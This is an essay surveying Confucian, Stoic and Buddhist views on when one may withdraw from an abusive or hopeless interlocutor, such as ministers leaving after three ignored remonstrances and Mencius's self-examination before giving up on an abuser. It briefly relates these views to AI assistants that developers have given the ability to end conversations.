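# When ethical traditions permit withdrawing from an abusive or hopeless interlocutor, and what this implies for AI assistants

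## What it means to withdraw, and the reasons given for it

Many ethical traditions ask people to be patient with those they advise, teach or correct, and many of the same traditions also set a point at which that patience may stop. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian collection of rules of conduct, sets one for ministers. Under a rule in its chapter *Qu Li II*, as published by the Chinese Text Project, a minister who has protested to his ruler three times, with reasons, about the ruler's conduct and has not been listened to should leave the ruler's service. A son whose parents ignore three such protests must stay, and follow up his protest with "loud crying and tears".

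Under this rule, the minister is free to leave once the ruler has ignored his third protest, whether the ruler mocked him or was perfectly courteous. Neglect and insult are different complaints, and the distinction is important.

### Leaving, declining, keeping silent, punishing

Withdrawal means ending or suspending an exchange or a relationship. Refusal is narrower, since the person declines one request but stays in the conversation. A minister who will not draft a tax edict but comes to court the next morning has refused, while one who resigns and leaves the country has withdrawn.

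Forbearance, the opposite policy, means continuing to deal patiently with someone who gives reason to stop. The Confucian philosopher Mencius argued for it in the fourth century BCE. In Chinese Notes' *Mencius*, which uses James Legge's Victorian translation, he says that people with ability train those who lack it, and that if they spurn the less able instead, the space between the two "will not admit an inch". In other words, gifted people who walk away from the rest lose most of their claim to be better.

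A withdrawal can be small. *Ethics and Epistemic Hopelessness* (Fritz 2020) describes two friends, one of whom, Wes, believes that all taxation is wrong. After going through nearly every argument on the subject, they agree not to discuss it again, and they remain friends.

Silence within a conversation can mean many things besides withdrawal. At a mourning visit, a nobleman called the Master of the Right mistook Mencius's good manners for withdrawal. He complained that everyone else had spoken to him and that Mencius had slighted him by staying silent. Mencius replied that he had been following the rules of the court, which forbade people to change places in order to talk.

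Punishment is harder to separate from withdrawal, because the two can look identical. Bhardwaj (2023), in *Giving Up on Someone*, notes that people think of exclusion both as a free choice of company and as a social sanction. The two need different justifications. A sanction needs an offence, and Mencius seems to have recognized this. When a disciple asked why he kept company with Kuang Zhang, whom the whole kingdom called unfilial, Mencius went through the five kinds of conduct that people of the time counted as unfilial and found Zhang guilty of none. Dropping the argument with Wes, however, requires no charge against Wes. The distinction blurs when a whole community agrees to stop speaking to one of its members, because the silence is then itself a penalty.

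How much a person gives up by leaving also varies. In Bhardwaj's terms, someone who gives up on a relationship withdraws but remains in some sense open to the other person, willing to hear news of them, act on new information, and perhaps start again. Someone who gives up on the person closes off, as far as they can, every future dealing that would leave themselves or others vulnerable to that person. One way to do this is to adopt a permanent "objective attitude", the philosopher P. F. Strawson's phrase for treating someone as a thing to manage and no longer as a party to a relationship. Bhardwaj argues on Kantian grounds that this is wrong, because it denies that the other person is a responsible agent. Another way is to cut someone off while still being angry with them, which at least treats them as answerable for what they did. Even then, Bhardwaj asks for due care beforehand, including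 some thought about how the break will affect the rest of the community. A person can end a conversation without taking either of these harsher positions.

### Abusive people and hopeless people

An abusive interlocutor insults, demeans or torments the person they are talking to. A hopeless interlocutor may be polite, but the person advising or teaching them judges that further advice or teaching will make no difference. A person can easily be one without being the other.

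Seneca's letter to his friend Lucilius, *On the Critical Condition of Marcellinus*, concerns a clever young Roman who is abusive but, so far, not hopeless. Seneca predicts that when a philosopher visits, Marcellinus will turn the conversation into a joke, first against himself and then against Seneca. He will bring up one philosopher caught in adultery, another who haunts the cafes and another who hangs about the court. Seneca intends to go anyway, because "I have not yet lost hope". He thinks the faults may only pause for a while, though they may end altogether if Marcellinus gets into the habit of pausing.

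In *Tsze Han*, the ninth book of the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings (Standard Ebooks edition), Confucius describes the reverse case, in which the other person is never rude. He says "I can really do nothing with him" about a man who assents to strict admonition and is pleased by gentle advice but does not change.

Wes, the friend who opposes taxation, is hopeless in a different way. The man in the *Analects* accepts the advice and fails to act on it, whereas Wes will not accept the conclusion in the first place. Fritz's definition deals only with belief, but it is more exact than anything in the older texts. A person is epistemically hopeless about a proposition when three things hold:

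- the proposition is true;
- even with a given body of arguments and information, and reasoning to a given standard, the person would not come to believe it;
- for some significant time to come, the person will not in fact have better information or reason any better than that.

The given body of information and the given standard can be set high or low, so hopelessness comes in degrees. A student whom one tutorial cannot reach may still be well within the reach of a term's teaching. The requirement of truth also matters, though an impatient adviser can easily forget it. If the adviser is wrong, the person who resists is unpersuaded but not hopeless in this sense. One failed argument does not show that a listener is hopeless either. Fritz points out that if someone else is about to offer a better argument that will succeed, the listener is not a lost cause in any interesting sense. Fritz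 also denies that there is a general moral objection to regarding people as hopeless, and holds that whether doing so is objectionable depends partly on the choices one faces.

A judgement that someone is hopeless is therefore partly a judgement about the adviser. In Mencius's account, a gentleman who meets with perverse treatment first asks whether he himself has lacked benevolence or propriety. If he finds that he has not, and the treatment continues, he asks whether he has failed to do his utmost. He concludes that the other is "a man utterly lost" only if the abuse continues even after that. Such a man is both abusive and hopeless, as the mocking ruler may be.

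### Five grounds for leaving

A ground is the reason a tradition gives for permitting or requiring withdrawal. Five of them recur.

1. Further effort is futile. Seneca compares wisdom to archery, an art whose practitioner should miss only sometimes, and concludes that the wise choose pupils who will make progress and withdraw from those they have come to regard as hopeless.
2. Staying would compromise the one who stays. In Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong II*, Mencius praises a charioteer who declined a post that would have meant driving improperly to suit a poor archer, and adds that nobody who has "bent himself" has ever made others straight.
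3. Leaving may do the other person good. Mencius remarked that when he did not think fit to teach someone, this too was a way of teaching them.
4. The teaching or the office deserves respect. In *To Kesin the Horsetrainer*, an early Buddhist discourse, Kesin tells the Buddha that he kills a horse which no method will tame, so that it will not disgrace his lineage of teachers.
5. Third parties need protection. Mencius laid part of the blame for a murder on the archery master who had taught the killer all his skill, even though the victim was the master himself.

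Futility looks like the simplest of these reasons and is probably the least sufficient on its own. Seneca imagines Lucilius objecting that advice uses nothing up, and that if you advise enough people, some are bound to benefit. If that were true, a listener's hopelessness would make leaving harmless but would give no one a reason to leave. Seneca answers that advice given indiscriminately grows stale and has too little effect on people it might have set right. So his case for leaving the hopeless rests partly on the interests of other people. He also sees some danger that Marcellinus will pull his helper down, which is a worry about compromise, but he accepts the risk in this case.

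The hope that leaving will do the other person good fits awkwardly with futility, since it assumes that something can still reach them. The two are compatible if something other than argument can do so. A ruler whom three speeches have failed to persuade might conceivably notice that the speaker has left. The economist Albert O. Hirschman made a related point about organisations in 1970. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* summarises his view that a member who leaves a group stops being complicit in what it does, and that the departure can also signal a dissatisfaction that leads the group to change.

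The pain of being insulted is not among these reasons. Seneca has decided to put up with taunts and expects to laugh at some of them. The gentleman in Mencius examines himself carefully when someone mistreats him, but he does not consider the mistreatment a calamity. Both writers treat an insult mainly as evidence about the person who makes it and about whether continuing would do any good.

### Five questions for any rule

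Knowing why a person may leave does not yet tell them when to go or how. A workable rule has to answer five questions:

1. What triggers withdrawal?
2. What must the person try first?
3. Who may not leave?
4. What form does leaving take?
5. Is there a route back?

Under the *Qu Li* rule, the time to withdraw depends on a count, while Seneca relies on judgement. Anyone can check whether a minister has protested three times, which helps protect him from a charge of impatience, though three half-hearted protests would presumably satisfy the rule. Seneca's test is harder to fake but also harder to apply. He warns against abandoning people too soon, and he would try drastic remedies just as a case is becoming hopeless.

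The Buddha is more systematic about what comes before withdrawal. He tells Kesin that he trains people sometimes mildly, by teaching good conduct and its results, and sometimes harshly, by teaching misconduct and its results, which include hell. Sometimes he combines the two. Only a person who responds to none of these methods stops being "worth speaking to or admonishing".

Whether someone may leave depends largely on their position. The son in the *Qu Li* may not, and Mencius makes a similar distinction between two Confucian masters whose towns faced raiders. Zengzi left and came back once the raiders had gone. Zisi stayed, asking who would help the prince guard the state if he left. Mencius approved of both, because Zengzi was a teacher and Zisi a minister, and each would have done what the other did had they exchanged places. In the *Qu Li*, however, the minister is the one who leaves.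 This is arguably because a minister may leave a ruler who will not listen, but not a state under attack. Zisi's case also shows that protecting third parties can be a reason to stay.

The form of a withdrawal includes how much the person says on leaving. Denouncing the other party is a separate decision from leaving, and a rule may permit someone to leave but forbid them to denounce. Under the *Qu Li* rules, an officer who leaves his state wears white, wails facing the country he has left, and does not tell anyone that he is free of guilt. A modern resignation can be similarly restrained. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 over profound disagreements with President Trump, but did not criticise him publicly until June 2020, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts.

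Whether the person who withdraws can return may depend on the party who stays behind. Mencius says that a good prince has a departing minister escorted to the border, recommends him to the state he is going to, and waits three years before taking back his fields and house. The princes of Mencius's own day tried to seize a departing minister and confiscated his property on the day he left.

These questions now arise for AI assistants because some of them can end a conversation, not just decline requests. Once a developer gives an assistant this ability, someone must decide when the assistant may leave and with whom it never should. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced such a tool for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. The company developed it mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, which none of the five old grounds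 quite covers.

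## Confucian ministers who remonstrate and then leave

Under the *Qu Li* rule, a minister leaves after three ignored protests, while a son stays and weeps. Remonstrance (*jian*) is reasoned protest to a ruler, parent or friend about their conduct. The rule says a minister should not remonstrate openly, so he makes his three attempts in private. This spares the ruler's face and lets him change course without seeming to give in, but it also means that outsiders have only the minister's word that he tried three times. The Chinese verb for leaving, *tao*, ordinarily means to flee, which is a little more drastic than the English translation printed by Chinese Text Project.

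The stock example is Cao Ji, a minister in the small state of Cao. The *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the court chronicle of the state of Lu, briefly records that in the winter of 670 BCE the Rong, a people outside the Chinese states, invaded Cao, and Cao Ji fled to Chen. The *Gongyang* commentary, an early work that interprets the chronicle's wording as moral judgment, discusses the entry in Chinese Text Project's *莊公二十四年*, its chapter on the twenty-fourth year of Duke Zhuang of Lu. By the chronicle's conventions, Cao had no ministers to record, so the commentator concludes that the chronicler made an exception for a worthy man. According to the commentary, when the Rong were about to attack, Cao Ji told his lord that they were numerous and had no sense of right, and begged him not to fight them in person. The lord refused. Cao Ji protested three times without success and then left, and gentlemen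 therefore held that he had understood the duty between ruler and minister.

Cao Ji's departure just as an army was coming is hard to reconcile with Mencius's praise of Zisi, also a minister, for staying when raiders threatened. The difference is presumably that Cao Ji had quarrelled with his lord about that army. The commentator approves of how Cao Ji acted, without asking whether his advice was sound or whether the state of Cao suffered for ignoring it. He Xiu, who annotated the commentary in the second century CE, gave some reasons for approving. A man takes office to put the Way (right conduct and good government) into practice, and if he cannot do that, he should not draw a salary. His departure also isolates a bad ruler, so it has a political effect and is not just a matter of the minister's conscience.

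### Why the son has to stay

The *Qu Li* gives no reason for treating sons differently. Zheng Xuan, a very influential Han dynasty commentator, gave one in two notes. He wrote that ruler and minister stay together while there is righteousness between them and part when there is not, but that the closest kin do not part, and that the weeping son is trying to move his parent. On this reading, the son has run out of arguments but is still appealing to his parent by weeping.

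Scholars at the Han court connected the contrast between ministers and sons to a theory of nature. They debated the classics at a conference in the White Tiger Hall in 79 CE, and Shi (2022), in *The Way to the White Tiger Hall Conference*, treats the *Baihutong* as the summary that followed. In *『白虎通義』諫諍篇について*, a study of that book's chapter on remonstrance, Masana Maegawa (2001) describes how the compilers fitted protest into the five phases (wood, fire, earth, metal and water), which Han thinkers used to classify almost everything. A minister who corrects his ruler is like metal straightening wood, and he may cut because he acts from duty. A son corrects his father out of affection, so he is like fire, which bends wood without damaging it.

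This explanation is weak, but it preserves an older idea that the two relations follow different principles. The Chinese Text Project's *Gong Sun Chou II* is the book of the *Mencius* that covers his time at the court of Qi. In it, an acquaintance scolds Mencius for ignoring a royal summons and reminds him that kindness governs the relation between father and son, while respect governs the relation between prince and minister.

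Fang's *To Obey or Not to Obey?* (2016) bases a modern version of the argument on consent. It interprets Mencius's ethics for ministers as resting on a contract that takes effect when a man accepts a ruler's salary. If he cannot do the work, or the ruler has no use for it, he has no claim to the pay. He may then end the contract on his own, and he ought to. A son has no such contract to end, because he was never hired. "Contract" is a more legal word than anything in Mencius, but it shows that leaving was a minister's duty as well as his right.

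In Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son*, a chapter of the *Xunzi*, a Confucian work of the third century BCE, a good son disobeys when obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or make them live like beasts. In Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*, a chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius indignantly rejects the idea that following a father's orders is enough to make a son filial, and says the son has to contend with his father when faced with wrongdoing.

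So a son may refuse as often as he must, but he may not withdraw. Mencius seems to have extended this ban to emotional withdrawal. Maegawa quotes a passage in which Mencius says that a son who feels no resentment at a parent's serious fault is drifting away from that parent, which is unfilial.

### Stopping before disgrace

Two of Confucius's disciples served the family that had taken over the government of Lu, and a member of that family asked him whether they were great ministers. He replied that a great minister serves his ruler by the Way and stops when he cannot, but he did not say how many protests should come first. Fang cites the line, *Analects* 11.24, as a sign that this was an old concern in the Confucian school. Confucius called the two disciples mere functionaries, though he added that even they would not go along with the murder of a father or a ruler. A great minister would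 leave well before things reached that point, rather than keep his post and refuse the worst orders.

Confucius applies the same pattern to friendship in *Analects* 12.23, where he tells a disciple to advise a friend loyally and guide him well, to stop if this does not work, and not to disgrace himself. Both passages use the phrase *bu ke ze zhi*, "stop when it is no use", but the minister stops by giving up his post, while the friend need only drop the subject, as the two friends in Fritz's example did with taxation.

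In *Analects* 4.26, the disciple Ziyou warns that a man who nags his ruler ends in disgrace, and a man who nags his friends loses them. The disgrace matters because a ruler who regards a minister as a nuisance will probably not listen to him on other subjects either, so one more protest in a lost cause may spoil the minister's chances where he could have succeeded. That is a good reason to drop a subject, but less clearly a reason to leave, and it is certainly not a reason to be timid. When Zilu, the boldest of the disciples, asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to oppose him to his face.

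### Office, kinship and courtesy in Mencius

Mencius was more exact about which officials had to speak up or leave. Chi Wa, an official in the state of Qi, had turned down a governorship and asked to be chief criminal judge, apparently because the judge could advise the king. After some months, Mencius asked him whether he had really found nothing to speak about. Chi Wa then protested to the king, who ignored him. He resigned and left, and it seems he wasn't expected to protest again first.

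People in Qi said this was good advice for Chi Wa, but they did not see Mencius following it himself. Mencius answered that an official should leave when others prevent him from carrying out his duties, and that a man whose office is to speak should leave when nobody heeds him. Mencius had no office and no duty to speak, so he could come and go as he pleased.

Mencius had applied much the same thinking to a governor, Kong Juxin, whose district had lost several thousand people to famine and flight. When the governor pleaded that relief was not in his power, Mencius asked whether a man who has taken charge of someone else's cattle and can find no pasture should return the herd to its owner or stand and watch it die. By this analogy, a governor who lacks the power to help his people should resign rather than stay and do nothing. The governor admitted his guilt.

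Mencius's exemption for himself is harder to accept. Elsewhere in the same book he goes on a mission of condolence as a high dignitary of Qi, and later he formally gives up his office. The twelfth-century commentator Zhu Xi answered that Mencius was a guest and teacher at court who drew no fixed salary. Fang agrees that pay is the deciding point and notes that Mencius avoided saying so. After he had left, Mencius did explain that he had wanted to go ever since his first interview with the king, and that he had declined a salary so that he would not have to change his mind. Robert Eno (2016), in the introduction to his translation of the *Mencius*, finds some of Mencius's self-justifications facile. Mencius gave grounds for that criticism by leading a mission while claiming to hold no office.

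In *Mencius* 5B9, the king of Qi asks about chief ministers, and Mencius asks which kind he means. Mencius says that ministers of the royal house protest when the ruler has serious faults and replace him if he repeatedly ignores them. The king changes colour, and once he recovers he asks about ministers from other families. Mencius says that they protest when the ruler has faults and leave if he repeatedly ignores them.

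Mencius specifies *serious* faults only for ministers who are the ruler's relatives, so an outsider may leave over a smaller fault, perhaps because a resignation does less damage than a deposition. The relatives may depose the ruler because, like the weeping son who stays at home, they cannot leave their family and need some other recourse. The son has only his tears because he cannot choose another father, but a royal family can put another of its members on the throne.

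The terms on which a man takes office also affect when he should leave it. In 6B14 Mencius describes three cases:

- The ruler receives him with full courtesy and undertakes to act on his advice. He leaves if the ruler does not act on it, even if the courtesy never slackens.
- The ruler offers courtesy but no prospect of acting on the advice. He leaves when the courtesy declines.
- He is starving, too weak to go out of his door, and the ruler is ashamed to let him die there. He may accept enough to stay alive.

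A ruler's rudeness and his failure to listen to advice are separate grounds for a minister to leave, and Mencius does not treat either as more basic than the other. A polite ruler who never listens has broken his word only if he led the minister to expect him to listen.

Rulers have duties to ministers who leave, and in *Mencius* 4B3 a ruler who neglects them forfeits his former ministers' mourning. The passage, from the book that Chinese Notes prints as *Li Lou II*, begins with a general principle: a ruler who treats his ministers as his hands and feet becomes their belly and heart, while one who treats them as dirt becomes their enemy. The king then asks how a ruler must behave for his former ministers to wear mourning for him. Mencius answers that a good prince follows a minister's advice while he serves and sees him off properly when he leaves. The princes of his own day, he says, ignore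 a minister's advice and then make trouble for him in the state he goes to. Mencius calls such a prince a robber and an enemy, and asks who would mourn for a robber.

In the next saying, 4B4, great officers may leave if a ruler kills scholars who have committed no crime, and scholars may move away if he slaughters innocent commoners. Members of each rank may therefore leave when people in the rank below are killed, without waiting until their own rank is targeted. The saying does not mention protest.

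### Three nights near the border

According to Eno, Mencius himself became a high adviser to the king of Qi in about 314 BCE, and soon afterwards Qi went to war to conquer the neighbouring state of Yan. The king seems to have lured Mencius into appearing to approve the attack beforehand. Mencius apparently concluded that the king wanted his reputation more than his advice, and resigned. The king's parting offer rather supports this interpretation. He proposed a house in the middle of the kingdom and 10,000 measures of grain to support Mencius's disciples, so that the officers and people of Qi would have an example to revere. The offer had nothing to do with Mencius's advice, and he turned it down and left Qi.

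On his way out, Mencius stopped for three nights in a town called Zhou. A man who hoped to persuade him to stay, on the king's behalf, kept vigil all night and then came to plead with him, but Mencius leaned on his stool and went to sleep. When the visitor took offence, Mencius asked which of them had broken with the other. He explained that a duke of Lu had kept Zisi from leaving only by having someone constantly at Zisi's side, and that his visitor had planned nothing of the kind for him.

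A critic named Yin Shi found Mencius's conduct undignified. He said that Mencius was a fool if he had not known that the king could never be a great ruler, and was after something for himself if he had known and come anyway. He also asked why Mencius took three nights to leave after he had failed. Mencius replied that three nights had still felt quick to him, because he was hoping that the king would change and was certain that the king would then recall him. He decided to go home only when he had left the town and nobody had come after him. In Bhardwaj's terms, he had given up on the relationship but not on the person, since he thought the king was still capable of good and hoped every day for a change. He did not want to be like the small-minded men who protest, lose their temper when the ruler says no, and then travel as far as they can before dark.

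Mencius had some evidence for his hope. When he told the king what the governor of the famine district had confessed, the king said the guilt was his own. After Yan rebelled, the king said he felt ashamed before Mencius. But a courtier immediately offered to explain the shame away, and the book mentions no change of policy. The king sounds much like the man in the *Analects* who assents to admonition and never reforms. Mencius's reluctance to go is also hard to reconcile with his claim that he had meant to leave since the first interview. The book gives only Mencius's side, since his followers compiled it, and Eno warns that they often put partisan motives before accuracy.

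### A ring or a broken ring

Han scholars described a formal way for a minister to delay his departure, which they called *daifang*, waiting for release. *先秦待放禮說考辨* (2008), a study of the early evidence, summarizes the rule. After three failed protests, the minister goes to the outskirts of the capital and waits for three years. He returns if the ruler sends him a *huan*, a complete jade ring, and leaves for good if the ruler sends a *jue*, a ring with a gap in it. The names are puns, since *huan* sounds like a word for returning and *jue* like a word for cutting off. Chapter 27 of the *Xunzi* also lists both among the jades that rulers use as messages, a *jue* to break with someone and a *huan* to reverse the break, but it does not mention a waiting period.

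In the *Baihutong*'s fuller account, the minister waits in the hope that the ruler will come to his senses. The ruler keeps paying the minister's salary to show that he wants him to stay. Two thirds goes to the minister and one third to his wife and eldest son, who keep up the ancestral sacrifices. If the ruler has already carried out the policy the minister opposed, the minister leaves at once because there is nothing to wait for. The custom's name, "release," protects the ruler by suggesting that he banished a guilty man, when the minister actually left because the ruler would not listen. Out of similar courtesy, the *Qu Li* forbids the departing minister to tell people that he is free of guilt.

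It is doubtful whether any minister waited like this before the empire. *先秦待放禮說考辨* finds real instances of the jades in early histories, but no pre-imperial case of a minister waiting in the suburbs. Later scholars may have invented the institution around the jades, or it may have been prescribed in the Zhou rites but never practiced. The study also rejects the most famous supposed example, the exiled poet Qu Yuan.

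Whether or not the custom was invented, it addresses a problem Mencius faced. He waited three nights without telling the king that he was waiting or what would bring him back. Under the rule of the rings, both sides know these things, and a ruler who has changed his mind can recall the minister by sending a piece of jade, without making a speech.

### The case for staying

These rules all treat leaving as honourable, but Confucius honoured other courses just as much. *Analects* 18.1 concerns three relatives of the last Shang king, who was notorious for his cruelty. *论语诠解英文版*, a Chinese edition of the *Analects* with an English translation and notes, identifies them as the king's elder brother Weizi and his uncles Jizi and Bi Gan. Weizi left the king. The king enslaved Jizi and killed Bi Gan, who had kept protesting. By tradition, the king had Bi Gan's chest cut open. Confucius called all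 three men humane and did not rank them.

None of the three fits Mencius's scheme. As royal kinsmen they should have replaced the king, but Weizi left, as Mencius said ministers outside the royal family should, and Bi Gan neither deposed the king nor left. In definitions that Maegawa quotes, Xunzi describes two kinds of minister who speak up. If the ruler will not listen, one leaves, which is remonstrance, and the other dies, which is *zheng*, or contention. Xunzi names Bi Gan as an example of contention and counts both kinds of minister as servants of the state.

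Later admirers went further. In *Establishing virtue and integrity* (Chinese Text Project), a chapter of the first-century BCE anthology *Garden of Stories*, Bi Gan's protest becomes more loyal as his death approaches. Nobody could suspect him of looking after himself, as they always could with a minister who leaves.

The *Classic of Filial Piety* gives another argument for staying. In it, Confucius says that a Son of Heaven, the ruler of the whole realm, would keep his empire even if he had no principles of his own, as long as he had seven ministers willing to contend with him. A feudal lord needs five and a great officer three. If that is right, every principled resignation weakens the restraint on the ruler, and the ministers most likely to resign are the ones who restrain him.

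The *Debates on Salt and Iron* records a court argument of 81 BCE. In Chinese Text Project's *相刺*, a chapter of that work, the Confucian scholars argue that advisers do no good for a ruler who ignores them, just as grain does no good for a hungry man who doesn't eat it. The last Shang king had Weizi and Jizi at court and other good men outside it, and still lost his kingdom. The scholars explain Mencius's departure from another court, Liang, in the same way. The king had asked about profit, Mencius had answered with benevolence, and neither had any use for the other. The case for staying to restrain a ruler therefore depends on whether he ever listens, and a minister may need years to find that out.

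Liuxia Hui, a judge in Lu, was dismissed three times, and someone asked why he did not leave the state. In *Analects* 18.2 he replies that if he serves honestly he will be dismissed wherever he goes, and that if he is willing to serve dishonestly he has no need to leave his parents' country. This argument works only if rulers are much the same everywhere. That assumption was plausible, and Mencius complained that the princes of his day were all much alike.

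In *Analects* 18.8, Confucius says that the judge Liuxia Hui lowered his aims and accepted disgrace, which 4.26 warns ministers to avoid, but that what he said and did was right. Liuxia Hui was also not afraid of corruption. According to Mencius, he used to say that a man could stand naked beside him without defiling him, though Mencius thought this attitude lacked dignity.

Some recluses thought Confucius should withdraw from society altogether. In *Analects* 18.6, he sends Zilu to ask two of them, Chang Ju and Jie Ni, the way to a ford. Jie Ni replies that the whole world is in flood and nobody can change it, so Zilu would do better to follow men who shun the world than a man who only shuns one bad ruler after another. Confucius sighs and says he cannot live among birds and beasts, so whom should he live with if not people? If the world followed the Way, he adds, he would not be trying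 to change it.

Jie Ni's distinction is useful because Confucius did leave rulers, but he would not give up public life. He left Qi when its duke called himself too old to employ him, and he left Lu after its chief minister accepted a gift of female musicians and the court did not meet for three days. In Analects 14.38, a gatekeeper recognises him as the man who does what he knows cannot be done. The remark may have been a jibe, but admirers have long taken it as praise, and Wu Xianwu, in a 2022 article in The Central Plains Culture Research, counts this habit of persisting as part of Confucius's "Worldly Wisdom". Zilu explained the habit in 18.7, after another recluse had slipped away before Zilu could argue with him. He said that a gentleman takes office to do his duty, already knowing that the Way will not prevail.

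If Zilu was right, futility alone cannot justify giving up on public service, but it can still justify leaving a particular ruler. A minister could follow both Zilu and the three-remonstrance rule as long as there was another court to try.

### One empire and nowhere else to serve

In 221 BCE the state of Qin finished conquering its rivals. Under Qin, and for most of the Han dynasty after it, a minister who left court was still inside the empire. The older rules for leaving had assumed that he could go to another state. In the *Qu Li*, an officer leaving his state may not take his sacrificial vessels across the frontier, so he leaves them with a colleague. In Mencius, a good prince recommends a departing minister to his next ruler. When the court musicians of Lu scattered, in *Analects* 18.9, some could choose among Qi, Chu, Cai and Qin.

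The *Baihutong*, a Han text, allows the ministers of feudal lords to leave. But it also records an opinion that the Son of Heaven's ministers cannot speak of release, because the whole world is his household. Under the same opinion, royal relatives may not leave either, because flesh and blood do not part.

Maegawa notes that the compilers quoted Confucian works in bulk but left out Mencius's statement that relatives depose a bad ruler and other ministers leave him. They also discussed remonstrance without telling the story of Bi Gan, Weizi and Jizi. Maegawa suggests, in the form of a question, that nobody could talk about changing rulers in a unified state, and thinks the compilers deliberately dropped the most extreme examples. This is an argument from silence, and other Han writers praised Bi Gan freely, as in the *Garden of Stories*. Still, scholars summarising a conference at court had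 more reason than most to be careful.

A minister could always resign and go home, but critics expected him to do it properly. Ying Shao, an official of the late second century CE, criticised a man who had taken off his cap, let his hair hang loose and walked out of his post. Ying Shao thought the man should have calmly asked for permission to retire, since even the ancients had waited to be released before leaving.

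The *Qu Li* minister protests in private and then leaves, but some Eastern Han officials stayed and spoke more bluntly. Xu (2025), in *東漢中後期直諫之風的興起*, traces the rise of blunt remonstrance to protests under Emperor An, who reigned from 106 to 125 CE. From 126 to 131, under the next emperor, Shun, no empress dowager was in control, and the eunuchs and the emperor's in-laws were weak. Confucian officials shared power with Shun and encouraged plain speaking at court. When he began to rely on in-laws and eunuchs after 132, the officials turned their protests on him. They regarded blunt protest as proof of loyalty and used it as a public test to tell clean officials from dirty ones. On Xu's account, this prepared the way for a later generation that collectively treated the court itself as filthy.

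The other choice was to leave public life altogether, as the recluse Jie Ni had. While there were many courts, a man could leave one ruler and stay in public life, as Confucius did for years. Once there was only one court, a minister who kept strictly to the three-remonstrance rule might well have to give up public life and farm, like the recluses. Teaching was a partial exception, since a former minister of the emperor could go home and teach for the rest of his life, as Mencius did after he left Qi.

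## Confucian teachers faced with insult or unwillingness to learn

A minister who left his ruler and went home to teach could still meet people who insulted him or would not learn. The three-remonstrance rule, under which a minister tests his ruler by protesting, only told him when to leave a court. For dealing with abuse, Mencius set out a different series of steps in 4B28, in which the gentleman tests himself.

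### Self-examination before giving up on an abuser

In Eno's translation of the *Mencius*, a man who cherishes and respects others can expect them to cherish and respect him. Outrageous treatment therefore suggests that he has done something to provoke it, and he looks for that first.

The insulted man asks whether he has failed in humanity or in courtesy. He has failed in humanity if he hurt the other man or ignored his interests, and in courtesy if his manner gave offence, even though he may have meant well. In either case the abuse is a complaint, though possibly an exaggerated one, and he should correct the fault before he considers giving up.

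If he finds no such fault and the abuse continues, he asks about a third quality, *zhong*. Eno translates it as good faith and Korea University's version as loyalty, while in Legge's the gentleman asks whether he has done his utmost. On any of these readings, good manners could hide the fault. A man can say kind things and bow at the right moments without caring much about the other person, who may well have noticed. Asking about *zhong* keeps the gentleman from passing the first check on appearances.

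If the abuse still continues, the gentleman concludes that his abuser is no different from an animal, and that there is no point in taking issue with one. He stops reproaching the man and troubling over him. Mencius does not say that the gentleman leaves the room, ends the acquaintance or tells anyone his decision, so he may be withdrawing only from the argument.

One outburst is therefore never enough to justify withdrawing. Mencius gives a shorter version in 4A4, saying that someone whose love gets no response should examine his humanity, and someone whose courtesy gets none should examine his respect. Another saying, which Korea University also translates, compares humanity to archery. An archer who misses looks for his own mistake instead of blaming the winner.

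The procedure lets the gentleman judge his own case without asking the other man what is wrong. He also never considers causes that have nothing to do with him. In 6A7 Mencius says that most young men turn vicious when harvests fail, although they were born no worse than anyone else. A hungry man might keep insulting someone who had treated him perfectly.

After giving up on the abuser, the gentleman goes back to worrying about himself. He reflects that the legendary emperor Shun was only a man yet became a model for the world, while he himself may still be a common villager. Shun is an awkward example because he never gave up on the people who abused him. In the story a disciple retells in 5A2, Shun's parents sent him to repair a storehouse roof, and his father set the building on fire. Later they sent him down a well and covered it. His brother Xiang, who took credit for the plots, came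 to collect Shun's belongings and found him playing the zither. Shun greeted Xiang warmly and asked for his help in governing. As emperor, Shun gave Xiang an estate but had officials run it so that Xiang could not mistreat the people there.

A brother may be no freer to leave than a son, in which case the story does not contradict 4B28. It still shows a man protecting other people from an abuser without breaking with him.

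Mencius still allowed that an insult can be a reason to refuse something. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018) gives an example of shame from 6A10, in which even a beggar will not take food that someone has trampled on. In the full passage, the food would save his life. Mencius thought righteousness grows from this sense of shame, so the beggar refuses because accepting would degrade him, not because the insult hurts. The charioteer declined to drive improperly for a similar reason.

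### Students who make no effort

Most of the students Confucius gave up on were not abusive. In *Analects* 7.8, he says he gives clues only to students who are already struggling to think, and prompts only to those struggling for words. If he holds up one corner of a subject and the student does not come back with the other three, he stops.

How final this refusal is depends on the last two words of the passage. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, translates them as "I teach no further". The Chinese text in Moran's *論語 Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius* has *bu fu*, literally "not again". That could simply mean that Confucius does not repeat the lesson, in which case the student can restart the teaching by working out a second corner.

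Confucius decided whether to teach people by their effort, and he treated lack of ability differently. In Analects 6.21 he says that one may not discuss the highest matters with people below the middle level, which leaves many other subjects open to them. He also asked for little payment, saying in 7.7 that he never refused to teach anyone who brought at least a bundle of dried sausages. But in 15.16 he says he can do nothing with people who are not always asking "What shall I do?"

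A bad reputation did not disqualify a student. The people of Hu Village were hard to talk to, and the disciples were uneasy when Confucius agreed to see a young man from there. He replied in Analects 7.29 that he approved of the young man's coming forward, not of what he had done before or might do after he left.

In *Analects* 15.8, Confucius says that a teacher can waste a person by not speaking with someone worth speaking to, or waste words by speaking with someone who is not. He says that the wise avoid both mistakes, but he gives no way to tell the two kinds of people apart. When in doubt, talking seems better, since wasting a person is presumably a greater loss than wasting words, though Seneca's warning about stale advice is one reason to hesitate.

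In 4A10, Mencius describes two kinds of people whom nobody can help. Those who "assault themselves" speak against courtesy and right, and one cannot reason with them. Those who "throw themselves away" say they are incapable of humanity or righteousness, and one cannot do anything for them. The first group are at least rude and may be abusive, while the second may be polite. Mencius describes both as injuring themselves, and he sounds more sorry for them than angry.

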